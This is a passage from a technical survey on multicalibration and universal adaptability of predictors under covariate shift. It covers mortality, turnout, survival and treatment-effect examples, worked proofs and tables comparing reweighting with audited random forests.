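Kim and colleagues therefore define a standard for $f$ by comparison with reweighting. Fix a class $\Sigma$ of possible propensity scores, such as all logistic regressions on the recorded features. A predictor is universally adaptable with slack $\beta$ if, for every target,

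$$\big\lvert\,\mathbb{E}_T[f(X)]-\mathbb{E}_T[Y]\,\big\rvert\;\le\;\text{error of reweighting with the best-fitting score in }\Sigma\;+\;\beta .$$

A predictor that outputs the true probabilities meets this standard with $\beta=0$ for any class, because averaging true probabilities over the target gives the true target average. Nobody can learn such a predictor from a finite sample, but the standard is still achievable because $f$ only has to work for the shifts that $\Sigma$ describes. *Multi-CATE* (2024), which builds on this idea for treatment effects, notes that much earlier work assumed the shift was known when the estimate was made.

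The condition that achieves this uses the odds of each score in $\Sigma$ as group functions. Write $\mathcal{C}$ for the class of all functions $c(x)=(1-\sigma(x))/\sigma(x)$ with $\sigma$ in $\Sigma$, and suppose that on the source $\lvert\mathbb{E}_S[c(X)(Y-f(X))]\rvert\le\alpha$ for every $c$ in $\mathcal{C}$. Then, under covariate shift, the error on any target satisfies

$$\big\lvert\,\mathbb{E}_T[Y-f(X)]\,\big\rvert\;\le\;\alpha+\min_{c\in\mathcal{C}}\mathbb{E}_S\big[\lvert w(X)-c(X)\rvert\big].$$

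The proof rewrites the target error as a weighted source average and then adds and subtracts $c$:

$$\mathbb{E}_T[Y-f]=\mathbb{E}_S[w\,(Y-f)]=\mathbb{E}_S[c\,(Y-f)]+\mathbb{E}_S[(w-c)(Y-f)].$$

The first term on the right is at most $\alpha$ in size by assumption. The second is at most $\mathbb{E}_S[\lvert w-c\rvert]$, because $Y$ and $f$ both lie between 0 and 1 and so differ by at most 1. The bound holds for every $c$ in the class, including the one nearest to $w$. Universal adaptability follows because the error of reweighting can't be negative.

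Reweighting with $c$ in place of $w$ has an error of $\mathbb{E}_S[(c-w)Y]$, which is also at most $\mathbb{E}_S[\lvert w-c\rvert]$. The predictor's worst-case error bound is therefore only $\alpha$ larger than the bound for reweighting, even though the predictor was fitted without any target data.

This condition is multiaccuracy, though the paper calls it multicalibration. The proof does not group cases by predicted value, so the theorem would apply even to the earlier predictor that split the second group into 1.0 and 0.6.

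### When the density ratio lies outside the class

The distance term in the bound is often too pessimistic. Since $w-c$ depends only on the features, the outcome $Y$ in the second term can be replaced by the true probability $p^*(X)$:

$$\mathbb{E}_S[(w-c)(Y-f)]=\mathbb{E}_S[(w-c)(p^*-f)].$$

A poorly chosen class therefore does harm only where the predictor is also wrong.

The hospital example from the previous section shows both effects. The multiaccurate predictor gave 0.2 to patients in neither group, 0.4 to older non-smokers, 0.6 to younger smokers and 0.8 to older smokers. Their true rates were 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. Suppose the target population is one quarter older non-smokers, one quarter younger smokers and one half older smokers. The density ratio for the four kinds of patient is then 0, 1, 1 and 2, which is the sum of the two group functions. The average prediction and the true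 rate in the target are both 0.65, even though every prediction for these patients is off by 0.1.

A clinic that treats only older smokers has a density ratio of 4 for them and 0 for everyone else. The nearest weighted sum of "over 65" and "smoker" is at a distance of 1 from that ratio, so the bound is uninformative. The predictor gives these patients 0.8 and their true rate is 0.9, so the actual error is 0.1. Reweighting does worse if its weights must also be a weighted sum of "over 65" and "smoker". If those weights are nonnegative and average 1, the estimated rate can't exceed 0.7.

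*Multicalibration Boosting* contains a more general bound, which only requires the class to contain a multiple of the density ratio $w$. If the class contains $Cw$, the tolerance $\alpha$ becomes $\alpha/C$. For example, if the target is a single group that makes up a share $\pi$ of the source, and the mix of people inside the group stays the same, auditing the group's indicator function gives a guarantee of $\alpha/\pi$. The theorem also covers several pooled sources, with a distance term for each source, weighted by its share of the pooled data.

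Getting individual predictions right in the target takes a much richer class. *HappyMap* derives what is needed for the mean squared distance from the true probabilities:

$$\mathbb{E}_T[(f-p^*)^2]=\mathbb{E}_S[\,w\,(f-p^*)(f-Y)\,].$$

The right-hand side is small only if the audit includes functions of the form $w\,(f-p)$, where $p$ is close to $p^*$. The guarantee thus requires a class that already contains a good approximation to the true probabilities, which is a strong requirement. Guarantees for prediction intervals are easier to obtain. If outcomes should exceed a lower limit 90% of the time, the same argument as for averages bounds the gap between 90% and the share of outcomes in the target that actually exceed it.

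### Fifteen-year mortality in two surveys

Kim and colleagues tested the method on two American health surveys. The source was the third National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), with 20,050 adults, and the target was the National Health Interview Survey (NHIS) of 1994, with 19,738. Death records show who in either survey died within 15 years, so they could check every estimate for the target. The features were age, sex, ethnicity, marital status, education, family income, region, smoking, health and body mass index.

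People aged 75 and over make up 13.7% of the NHANES sample and 6.8% of the NHIS sample, and white respondents make up 43% of NHANES and 76% of NHIS. These differences arise partly because Kim and colleagues applied survey weights to NHIS but not to NHANES. Mortality was 27.67% in NHANES, the source, and 17.57% in NHIS, the target. Applying the source's death rates in six age bands to the target's age mix gives about 20.6%, so age alone accounts for about seven of the ten percentage points between the two rates.

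The table compares six estimates. The simplest is the source's own death rate. Two use reweighting, one with a single propensity score for the whole population and the other with a separate score for each group. The other three average the predictions of a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. The first forest was trained on the source and left uncorrected. The second was trained the same way, then corrected by MCBoost with ridge regression (a linear regression that keeps its coefficients small) as the auditor. The third, the hybrid, was trained on source cases with propensity weights, so it needed data from the target. Errors are in percentage points, and a positive error means the estimate was too high.

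| | Source mean | Reweighting, one score | Reweighting, score per group | Forest | Corrected forest | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 10.10 | 2.37 | – | 1.11 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Men | 11.80 | 2.51 | 0.91 | −0.34 | 0.11 | −1.34 |
| Women | 8.63 | 2.40 | 3.99 | 2.43 | 0.90 | 1.89 |
| Age 18–24 | 1.57 | 0.00 | −0.39 | 6.03 | 1.76 | 5.18 |
| Age 25–44 | 1.84 | −0.20 | −0.41 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.29 |
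| Age 45–64 | 5.05 | −0.75 | −0.41 | 0.86 | −0.29 | 0.04 |
| Age 65–69 | 3.09 | −4.23 | −5.23 | −3.52 | −1.99 | −5.40 |
| Age 70–74 | 4.21 | −1.36 | 0.47 | −3.02 | 0.61 | −4.07 |
| Age 75+ | 4.22 | 3.53 | 2.85 | 0.51 | 2.19 | −0.25 |
| White | 18.55 | 3.53 | 0.75 | 1.03 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| Black | 4.14 | −4.00 | −0.48 | −0.66 | −0.52 | −1.30 |
| Hispanic | 8.20 | 1.73 | 0.48 | 2.91 | 1.55 | 2.84 |
| Other | 6.66 | −0.02 | −3.54 | 3.52 | −2.06 | 2.44 |

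Overall, the corrected forest came within about half a point of the true rate without training on any target data. The hybrid was only slightly closer. Even if NHIS were a simple random sample, its death rate would have a standard error of about 0.27 points.

Large errors also cancel in the hybrid's overall figure. Its estimate was 5.18 points too high for the youngest group and 5.40 and 4.07 points too low for people aged 65 to 69 and 70 to 74. Weighted by the target's age mix, the positive errors add up to 0.83 points and the negative ones to 0.48, for a net error of 0.35. The corrected forest's advantage is in the group estimates. Its average absolute error across the twelve groups is 1.11 points, compared with 1.66 for reweighting with a score per group and between 2.0 and 2.2 for the other forests and for reweighting with one score. This average is crude because the groups overlap and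 differ in size.

Reweighting with one score gives an overall estimate that is 2.37 points too high. Yet its errors within the age bands are mostly small and negative, and they average −0.33 points when weighted by the target's age mix. The source sample must therefore still have had too many old people after reweighting. The fitted score evidently missed part of the shift, and the distance term in the theorem describes this misspecification.

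The correction reduced the forest's error in eleven of the twelve groups, but the corrected forest was not always the best choice. Among people aged 18 to 24, of whom 2.23% died, the original forest predicted a death rate of 8.26%. The correction lowered this to 3.99%, an error of 1.76 points. Using the same age group's death rate in the source as the prediction gives an error of 1.57 points, so an analyst could have done as well without a model. The difference between those two errors is well within sampling noise, but both are large relative to the 2.23% death rate, and both kinds of reweighting came much closer.

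For people aged 75 and over, the correction raised the error from 0.51 to 2.19 percentage points. In this age group, 90.5% of people in the source survey died, compared with 86.3% in the target. The forest's average prediction for the target was 86.8%, and the correction raised it to 88.4%, closer to the source's rate. The forest may have predicted too few deaths among the oldest people in the source, and this error may have happened to offset a real difference between the surveys. Auditing removes errors that are visible in the source labels, including those that would have made predictions more accurate in the target. If people with identical records had different death rates in the two surveys, the covariate shift assumption fails and the theorem doesn't apply.

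The table doesn't include a forest recalibrated without group information, so readers can't separate the effect of auditing from that of recalibration in general. It also reports only averages, which don't show whether the outcome occurred for 30% of the people in the target population with a predicted risk of 30%.

### Turnout under an amplified shift

In the second experiment, Kim and colleagues chose how strong to make the shift. They used 31,319 opt-in online interviews from the Pew Research Center and a reference sample of 20,000 people from high-quality surveys. The outcome was whether a person voted in the 2014 midterm election, and the features were age, sex, education, ethnicity and census division.

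They first fitted a propensity score $\sigma$ between the two samples and then raised its odds to a power $q$:

$$w_q(x)\;\propto\;\left(\frac{1-\sigma(x)}{\sigma(x)}\right)^{q}.$$

At $q=0$ there is no shift, and at $q=1$ the shift is as fitted. If one kind of person has three times the weight of another at $q=1$, they have 27 times the weight at $q=3$. The researchers used these weights to sample each target from the opt-in interviews. People with the same features therefore vote at the same rate in source and target, so the experiment tests covariate shift alone. The researchers fitted $\sigma$ in three ways: a logistic regression with linear terms, one with pairwise interactions as well, and a decision tree.

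The errors of the source mean and the uncorrected forest grew in proportion to $q$ under all three shifts, though the forest's error grew slowly under the tree-based shift. The hybrid did better but was still clearly biased under the logistic shifts. Reweighting was nearly unbiased even when the shift was extreme, but its estimates varied widely from sample to sample, especially under the logistic shifts. The forest audited with ridge regression had a low error, comparable to that of reweighting, and its estimates varied less. Auditing with decision trees worked under the tree-based shift but left a considerable error under the logistic shifts.

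Reweighting has higher variance when the weights are more unequal. If the weights average 1, a weighted sample of $n$ people is roughly as precise as an equally weighted sample of $n/\mathbb{E}_S[w^2]$. Suppose the logarithm of the weights is normally distributed with standard deviation $q$. Then $\mathbb{E}_S[w^2]=e^{q^2}$, and 31,319 weighted interviews are as precise as about 11,500 equally weighted ones at $q=1$, 570 at $q=2$ and 4 at $q=3$. A tree assigns the same score to everyone in a leaf, which probably kept the weights less extreme and would explain why the variance was worse under the logistic shifts.

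Analysts often use trimming, which limits the most extreme weights. In the turnout study, trimming reduced the variance considerably but increased the error under extreme shifts. It replaces the true density ratio with one that is too small for the people most typical of the target population.

It is less obvious why ridge auditing worked under the logistic shifts, since the density ratio there is an exponential function of the features and ridge regression fits linear functions. Take a single feature with values −1, 0 and 1, equally common in the source, and a density ratio proportional to $e^{qx}$. The distance to the nearest linear function is 0.13 at $q=1$, 0.32 at $q=2$ and 0.43 at $q=3$, so the bound gets much weaker as the shift grows. But if the predictor is unbiased against every linear function and is off by 0.05 at the middle value, its error in the target is only 0.007, 0.016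 and 0.021 for the same three values of $q$. A class that only approximates the density ratio can therefore be good enough when the predictor's remaining errors are small.

Kim and colleagues take the failure of tree auditing as a sign that the audited class must suit the shift. But the theory in *Multicalibration Boosting* suggests that tree auditing should have worked with unlimited data and enough passes, because sums of many trees can approximate almost any density ratio, including a logistic one. In practice the algorithm stops early, and a tree fitted to limited data may miss a gradual trend that a linear regression detects easily.

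Simulations in *Multicalibration Boosting* gave the opposite ranking. Linear auditors reduced the error only slightly, and tree auditors reduced it much more. The target subgroups and weighted populations were defined by nonlinear functions of two features, and the outcome also depended nonlinearly on those features. The paper suggests that trees may be the safer default when little is known about the coming shift. The turnout study is evidence against relying on that advice, because the tree auditor failed there even under plain logistic shifts. An analyst who can't predict the form of the shift could audit with both types of auditor.

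A very strong shift remains difficult whichever auditor is used. For a density ratio that the auditors can represent, the earlier bound of $2\alpha/\kappa$ on the remaining bias becomes $(2\alpha/\kappa)\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_S[w^2]}$. The quantity $\mathbb{E}_S[w^2]$ also inflates the variance of reweighting. With $\alpha=0.01$, a perfect auditor ($\kappa=1$) and the weights from the illustration above, the bound is 0.03 at $q=1$, 0.15 at $q=2$ and 1.8 at $q=3$, where it is useless. Ridge auditing did better in the experiment than such a bound would suggest, but this is not guaranteed elsewhere.

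Kim and colleagues acknowledge that both methods fail for a group missing from the source. The failure is easier to notice with reweighting, because anyone who fits a propensity score can see that some people in the target have almost no counterparts in the source. A hospital that receives only the finished predictor gets an ordinary-looking probability for every patient, so whoever publishes the predictor should also describe the people it was fitted on.

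## Survival and treatment-effect predictions that must stay calibrated after the shift

A correct regional average is of little use to a doctor deciding about one patient. Kern, Kim and Zhou (2024), in *Multi-Accurate CATE is Robust to Unknown Covariate Shifts*, mention the Framingham score for heart disease, which overestimates risk in Asian populations, and a sepsis score from the health software company Epic, which performed poorly in a study of another population. Hospitals apply such scores to individual patients, so the scores must stay calibrated in the new population. This requires a stricter audit than the theorem on target averages does.

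### Who is behind each prediction

Take all the patients who receive the prediction $v$. Under covariate shift, weighting source cases by the density ratio $w$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_T\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(X)=v\}(Y-v)\big]=\mathbb{E}_S\big[w(X)\,\mathbf{1}\{f(X)=v\}(Y-v)\big].$$

The left side is the calibration error at $v$ in the target, multiplied by the share of target patients who receive $v$. Summing its absolute value over all $v$ gives the ECE in the target. Wu and colleagues show that the target's calibration error is therefore exactly the source's error weighted by the density ratio. Calibration is guaranteed only if the audited class contains $w(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{f(x)=v\}$ for every predicted value $v$, not just $w$.

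In the surgical example, the multiaccurate predictor gave 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 to patients whose true rates were 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. These groups made up a quarter, a quarter and a half of the target, so the right-hand side is −0.025, −0.025 and 0.05 for the three predictions. An audit with $w$ alone measures only the sum, which is zero. Auditing each predicted value separately finds all three errors, and their absolute values add up to an ECE of 0.1.

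Even perfect calibration on the source can be lost, as happened to the constant prediction of 0.6 when the second group grew to 90% of the population. In general, if $f$ is calibrated on the source, its error at $v$ in the target is

$$\mathbb{E}_T[Y\mid f(X)=v]-v=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_S\big(w(X),Y\mid f(X)=v\big)}{\mathbb{E}_S[\,w(X)\mid f(X)=v\,]} .$$

Among patients with the same prediction, the numerator measures whether those who become more common in the target also have more events. If everyone with a given prediction has the same density ratio, the numerator is zero and calibration carries over without further audit. Predictions therefore stay calibrated at a hospital with more high-risk patients, as long as each prediction is still given to the same mix of patients.

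### Large errors at rare predictions

An ECE of 0.01 in the target can still allow a large error for a small group of patients, because ECE is an average. Suppose 5% of target patients receive the prediction 0.8 and all other predictions are calibrated. The ECE is 0.01 if only 60% of those patients have the outcome, because $0.05\times0.2=0.01$. If doctors operate only on patients with a prediction of 0.8, all of the error is among the patients they operate on.

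The audit's tolerance applies to each predicted value separately, so with a tolerance of 0.01 and ten predicted values the ECE could reach 0.1.

Limiting the error to 0.02 among the 5% of target patients with a prediction of 0.8 requires a tolerance of $0.05\times0.02=0.001$ for that prediction. Estimating the weighted source error with a standard error that small takes about 8,000 source patients if the prediction is as common in the source as in the target. If only 0.5% of source patients receive it, and each has a density ratio of 10, it takes about 80,000. In both cases, about 400 source patients must have that prediction. The new hospital can calculate the share of its patients who receive each prediction without knowing any outcomes. Dividing the tolerance by that share gives the largest error that the guarantee allows for that prediction.

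### Keeping the guarantee for every group

A hospital may also want predictions to remain calibrated within each group $c$ after the shift. The same step as before gives

$$\mathbb{E}_T\big[c(X)\,\mathbf{1}\{f(X)=v\}(Y-v)\big]=\mathbb{E}_S\big[w(X)\,c(X)\,\mathbf{1}\{f(X)=v\}(Y-v)\big],$$

so the source audit must cover the product $w\,c$. Wu and colleagues' assumption that the class already contains every such product, known as closure, takes care of this. Multicalibration then transfers to every target under consideration with the same tolerance.

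Closure is a very strong requirement. If $w\,c$ is in the class, then so are $w^2c$, $w^3c$ and the products of $c$ with all higher powers of $w$. In the example where the second group grew from half of the population to 90%, $w$ is 1.8 for that group, and $1.8^{10}$ is about 357. Multiplying any nonzero error in the group by such weights eventually pushes it past a fixed tolerance, so the condition, taken literally, allows no error there.

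The transfer theorem in *Multicalibration Boosting* needs only one multiplication. The analyst picks a class of groups $\mathcal{C}$ and a class of candidate density ratios, and audits all products of the two on the source. The theorem then promises multicalibration in the target for $\mathcal{C}$, but not for the products. For groups with values between 0 and 1 and a candidate $\tilde w$, adding and subtracting $\tilde w$ as in the proof for averages gives

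$$\big\lvert\mathbb{E}_T[c(X)(Y-f(X))]\big\rvert\le\alpha+\mathbb{E}_S\big[\,c(X)\,\lvert w(X)-\tilde w(X)\rvert\,\big].$$

In the theorem, the last term is a root-mean-square distance times a constant. Calibration at each predicted value requires $\mathcal{C}$ to include the slices $\mathbf{1}\{f(x)=v\}$ of each group.

Suppose a slice contains 5% of the source, its true density ratio is 1.8, and the nearest candidate ratio is 1.5. The last term is then $0.05\times0.3=0.015$, and with $\alpha=0.01$ the bound is 0.025. The slice makes up 9% of the target, so its average prediction could be off by as much as $0.025/0.09\approx0.28$. A moderate mistake about the shift can leave a small group with only a weak guarantee, although the actual error is lower if the predictor was already accurate there.

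The paper's simulated shifts don't test this part of the theorem, because the paper reports average bias and squared error on the reweighted populations, not calibration at each predicted value. In a separate simulation without a shift, MCBoost with tree auditors substantially reduced a random forest's errors in slices defined by both group and prediction.

### Several sources at once

For several sources, the theorem's bound on the target average has a distance term for each source, but the theorem requires only an audit of the pooled data. This condition appears too weak as stated, as shown by an example with three kinds of patient and two hospitals that each contribute half of the data.

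| | Kind A | Kind B | Kind C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share at hospital 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Share at hospital 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Share in the target | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Density ratio, target to hospital 1 | 2/3 | 4/3 | 4/3 |
| Density ratio, target to hospital 2 | 4/3 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| True rate minus prediction | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.45 |

In an audit of the pooled data with both density ratios, the errors cancel exactly for each ratio, so the predictor passes with $\alpha=0$. Both ratios are in the audited class, so every distance term is also zero. The average prediction in the target is still 1.7 percentage points too high, although the theorem would allow no error there.

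The auditor can repair this by weighting each hospital's patients by that hospital's own ratio, which requires keeping track of where each record came from. Alternatively, the auditor can use the ratio of the target to the pooled data, which is 8/9 for kinds A and B and 4/3 for kind C, and apply the theorem for a single source. If one hospital has no patients of some kind, the ratio to that hospital is infinite, but the ratio to the pool is finite as long as another hospital treats such patients.

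### Survival times that nobody observed in full

In many medical studies the outcome is the time until an event, such as a heart attack. Some patients leave the study or reach its end before the event happens. Their records are censored, meaning that we know only that the event had not happened by a certain date. A hospital can't compute the residual $Y-f(X)$ for these patients, so it can't run the audit directly.

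Ye and Li (2024), in *Multicalibration for Modeling Censored Survival Data with Universal Adaptability*, adapt MCBoost to this problem. The target is again a hospital that has patient records but no outcomes. They predict the probability of surviving to a time $t$ and the restricted mean survival time, which is the average time survived, counting only time up to $t$.

In place of each missing outcome they use a pseudo-observation. The starting point is the Kaplan–Meier estimate $\hat S(t)$ of the share of patients who survive to $t$. At each death, it takes the fraction of patients still under observation who survive that moment, and it multiplies these fractions together. The pseudo-observation for patient $i$ compares the estimate with and without that patient:

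$$\hat Y_i=n\,\hat S(t)-(n-1)\,\hat S_{-i}(t).$$

Suppose there are four patients. One dies after one year, one leaves the study after two, one dies after three and one is still alive after four. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of survival to three and a half years is $\tfrac34\times\tfrac12=0.375$. The pseudo-observations, in the same order, are 0, 0.5, −0.5 and 1.5, and they also average 0.375. Two of them lie outside the range from 0 to 1 and make no sense as outcomes of individual patients, but they work as labels because the audit uses only averages. MCBoost then runs as usual with these labels in place of $Y$.

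The method assumes that, for patients with the same features, survival and censoring times don't depend on which hospital they attend. This is the covariate shift assumption extended to censoring. Censoring must also be independent of survival and the features, or at least independent of them within each of a finite number of patient categories. If the sickest patients in a category tend to drop out, the Kaplan–Meier estimate is too high, and the audit then introduces the same bias into the predictor.

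Ye and Li tested the method in simulations and in a cardiovascular risk study with two large prospective cohorts. They report that the corrected predictor was competitive with propensity weighting on the unlabelled target, both overall and across subpopulations. Because they set out to estimate average survival probabilities and restricted means, these results support using the method for populations and groups. The results are weaker evidence that a patient at the new hospital can rely on a predicted survival chance of 80%.

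### Treatment effects

Treatment effects are harder still, because nobody sees the same patient both with and without the treatment. Write $Y(1)$ for a patient's outcome with treatment and $Y(0)$ for the outcome without it. The conditional average treatment effect, or CATE, is

$$\tau(x)=\mathbb{E}[\,Y(1)-Y(0)\mid X=x\,].$$

Kern and colleagues start with a simple estimator, the T-learner. It fits one model to the outcomes of treated patients and another to those of untreated patients, then subtracts the second prediction from the first. Before subtracting, they run MCBoost on each model using held-out data.

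Each model is subject to a shift even if it stays in the same hospital. Suppose half of the patients are old, and doctors treat 80% of the old patients and 20% of the young ones. The model for treated patients is then trained on a group that is 80% old. Matching this group to the hospital's whole population requires weights of $0.5/0.8=0.625$ for old patients and $0.5/0.2=2.5$ for young ones. Moving the model to another hospital multiplies these weights by the usual density ratio. Kern and colleagues therefore audit for both shifts together.

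Their guarantee assumes that patients with the same features would have the same potential outcomes on average whether or not they got the treatment, as in a randomized trial. If the audited class contains the necessary weights multiplied by each group function, the estimate $\tilde\tau$ satisfies

$$\big\lvert\,\mathbb{E}_T\big[c(X)\big(\tilde\tau(X)-(Y(1)-Y(0))\big)\big]\,\big\rvert\le 2\alpha$$

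for every group $c$ and every target that the weights cover. The tolerance doubles because the errors of the two models can add up. With $\alpha=0.01$, the average effect in a group that makes up 10% of the target could be off by 0.2. A treatment that lowers the risk of death from 0.3 to 0.2 has an effect only half that size.

This is multiaccuracy. Kern and colleagues state that they don't study the calibration of treatment effects, and calibrating both models wouldn't be enough to ensure it. In the following example, a randomized trial includes four equally common kinds of patient, and the outcome is recovery.

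| | Kind A | Kind B | Kind C | Kind D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted rate with treatment | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| True rate with treatment | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Predicted and true rate without treatment | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Predicted effect | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| True effect | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.3 |

Both models are perfectly calibrated, since patients with a predicted recovery rate of 0.6 under treatment recover 60% of the time and those with 0.4 recover 40%. But every predicted effect is wrong by 0.1, and the treatment harms kind C, for whom the predicted effect is zero. To find these errors, the auditor must group patients by predicted effect and check both models within each group. For a new population, it must also weight the groups by the density ratios.

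Kern and colleagues apply the same method to a large observational study combined with a small randomized trial. In the observational study, doctors may have chosen the treatment for reasons missing from the records, which biases the estimated effect. The trial avoids this bias but is too small to estimate effects for many kinds of patient. Kern and colleagues therefore fit the two models on the observational data and correct them on the trial. This can work with little data if the bias has a simple form. For example, a linear auditor can detect from a few hundred patients that the observational estimates overstate the benefit for older people, but it would miss a bias confined to a small group defined by a combination of features.

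Kern and colleagues tested the approach in simulations with increasingly strong covariate shifts and in a partly simulated case study based on the Women's Health Initiative, which ran a trial and an observational study in parallel. Auditing reduced bias and mean squared error under these shifts. But they don't recommend it as a replacement for specialized methods when source and target are the same, because those methods are designed to use the available data more efficiently. Auditing is most useful when a hospital doesn't know in advance where others will apply its estimates.

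### Intervals that keep their coverage

For a continuous outcome, such as length of stay, a hospital may prefer an interval to a single number. For a lower limit $\ell(x)$ with 90% coverage, meaning that 90% of outcomes reach or exceed it, the condition that *HappyMap* audits is

$$\big\lvert\,\mathbb{E}_S\big[c(X)\big(\mathbf{1}\{Y\ge\ell(X)\}-0.9\big)\big]\,\big\rvert\le\alpha\quad\text{for every } c\text{ in }\mathcal{C}.$$

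If outcomes fall below the limit too often in some group, the algorithm lowers the limit there. The proof that this process ends assumes that small changes to the limit change coverage only slightly. Auditing both a lower and an upper limit gives a two-sided interval, with twice the tolerance.

When the group functions include candidate density ratios, coverage on an unseen target differs from 90% by at most $\alpha+\beta$, where $\beta$ is the root-mean-square distance between the true density ratio and the nearest candidate. Adding group functions multiplied by these ratios extends the guarantee to groups in the target. The guarantee is still weak for rare groups, because a tolerance of 0.01 allows coverage as low as 70% in a group that makes up 5% of the target.

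Correct coverage alone also doesn't make an interval useful. A hospital could set the lower limit to minus infinity for a random 90% of patients and to plus infinity for the rest. This gives exactly 90% coverage in every group and every population, but the limits contain no information about the patients. A stricter criterion called multivalidity rules this out by requiring the right coverage at each value of the limit, just as multicalibration requires the right average at each predicted value. *HappyMap* can also enforce multivalidity, though the intervals may become much longer. The paper shows that even without multivalidity, under some technical conditions, the corrected limits stay close to the best possible ones if the initial limits are close to them.

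Conformal prediction, a common way to build such intervals, measures a model's errors on held-out cases and makes the intervals wide enough to cover new cases at the chosen rate. The basic method guarantees this rate on average over one population. Tibshirani and others extended it to covariate shift, but their method needs the exact density ratio, while *HappyMap* needs only a class of functions that contains a close approximation.

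Conditional coverage, meaning 90% coverage for patients with any given features, would require the condition above to hold with $\alpha=0$ for every possible function $c$. No finite sample can ensure this when hardly any two patients have the same features. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès relax the requirement to a chosen class of functions, so their intervals also keep their coverage under shifts whose density ratios belong to that class. *HappyMap* has the same kind of condition, but Gibbs, Cherian and Candès work from finite samples. *Multicalibration Boosting* criticizes the main algorithm in *HappyMap* for assuming exact averages and a search that finds any remaining violation. An appendix to *HappyMap* gives a version for finite samples, but it does not address how much computation the search takes.

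### A bound on the error of individual predictions

Predictions that are calibrated in the target can still be inaccurate, since a constant can be calibrated. Wu and colleagues prove a bound on squared error for a predictor with $m$ different values and a slack $\gamma$. They require the closure condition and a rich enough class of group functions. The class is rich enough if, in any part of a target population with a share above $\gamma/m$ where the true probabilities have a squared error at least $\gamma$ lower than the best constant's, some function in the class also has a squared error at least $\gamma$ lower. If the squared multicalibration error on the source is at most $\gamma^6/(256m^2)$, the predictor's squared error on every target exceeds the lowest possible by at most $3\gamma$.

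With $\gamma=0.1$ and ten predicted values, the multicalibration error may be at most

$$\frac{0.1^6}{256\times10^2}\approx4\times10^{-11}.$$

This is a squared quantity, so the ordinary error is about 0.000006. Estimating even one average outcome that precisely takes about 6.4 billion labelled cases if the outcome occurs half the time. Even with that precision, the theorem allows an excess squared error of 0.3, which is again more than the maximum of 0.25 from predicting 0.5 for everyone.

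Most of this data requirement comes from the change of population. Without a shift, the result that Wu and colleagues build on requires a squared error of $\gamma^3/(16m)$, or an ordinary error of 0.0025 here, and 40,000 cases would be enough to estimate one average that precisely. Only the ordinary calibration error transfers exactly between populations, so the proof converts the squared error to an ordinary one, moves it to the target and converts it back. The resulting bound on the target's squared error grows with the square root of the original squared error.

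The proof also appears to omit a factor. It assumes multicalibration for functions with values between −1 and 1, then applies it to the products of those functions and the density ratio, which can fall outside that range. If the density ratio reaches 10, dividing the products by 10 repairs the step, but the permitted squared error falls by another factor of 100.

A smaller $\gamma$ makes the guarantee meaningful but the requirement even harder to meet. At $\gamma=0.01$ the permitted excess is 0.03, and the squared multicalibration error must be below $4\times10^{-17}$, before any correction for large density ratios. The theorem shows that a rich enough class can make a multicalibrated predictor accurate on every target it covers, but a hospital can't use it to determine how accurate its own predictor will be.

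## Calibration on several domains and invariant prediction in a two-feature example

The transfer guarantees in the last two sections assume covariate shift. Wald and colleagues study cases where that assumption fails, using labelled data from several domains, such as hospitals.

Their theory distinguishes three kinds of feature, which they illustrate with lung cancer. Smoking is a cause of the disease. Infections visible on a chest X-ray are a consequence of it and look the same at every hospital. Marks that technicians put on X-rays may also correlate with the disease, but the correlation varies by hospital, so they are spurious. Nobody has to know in advance which kind each feature is.

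### A shadow and a mark

The simplest version has two yes/no features. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* introduced it as a simplified form of an experiment in which Arjovsky and colleagues coloured handwritten digits red or green. Here the features are a shadow on the lung and a technician's mark. Half of the patients at every hospital have the disease, and the two features are independent among patients with the same diagnosis.

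The shadow doesn't match the diagnosis for 25% of patients at every hospital, either because a healthy patient has one or because a sick patient doesn't. The mark doesn't match the diagnosis for 10% of patients at hospital 1 and 20% at hospital 2, the two training domains. At a new hospital, technicians mostly mark the X-rays of healthy patients, and the mark doesn't match the diagnosis for 90% of patients.

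Suppose a predictor uses only the mark and learns from equal numbers of patients from the two training hospitals. It predicts 0.85 for patients with a mark and 0.15 for the rest, and is calibrated on the pooled data. But 90% of marked patients have the disease at hospital 1 and 80% at hospital 2, so the prediction of 0.85 is off by 0.05 at each. At the new hospital, only 10% of marked patients have the disease, so the prediction is off by 0.75. A predictor that uses only the shadow predicts 0.75 or 0.25 and is calibrated at all three hospitals.

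| Squared error | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | New hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark only | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.65 |
| Both features, fitted to pooled data | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.49 |
| Shadow only | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 for everyone | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

An ordinary learning algorithm would choose the predictor that uses both features, because it has the lowest error on the training data. That predictor gives 0.94 to patients with a shadow and a mark, 0.35 to those with only a shadow, 0.65 to those with only a mark and 0.06 to those with neither. When the two features disagree, it follows the mark, so it misclassifies 90% of patients at the new hospital. Checking calibration at each training hospital separately would have revealed the problem. Of the patients given 0.35, 25% have the disease at hospital 1 and 43% at hospital 2.

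### Calibration on every domain and invariance

Wald and colleagues prove that a predictor calibrated on every training domain is invariant, meaning that each prediction has the same outcome rate in every domain where it occurs. They also prove that if $f$ is invariant, some function $g$ makes $g(f(X))$ calibrated on every training domain, with squared error no higher than that of $f$ on each domain.

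The first claim follows directly from the definitions, since the outcome rate at prediction $v$ equals $v$ in every domain. For the converse, let $g(v)$ be the outcome rate among patients with prediction $v$. Because $f$ is invariant, this rate doesn't depend on the domain, so one function $g$ works for all of them and replacing $v$ by $g(v)$ makes the predictor calibrated on each. The squared error in domain $e$ splits into two parts:

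$$\mathbb{E}_e[(Y-f)^2]=\mathbb{E}_e[(Y-g(f))^2]+\mathbb{E}_e[(g(f)-f)^2].$$

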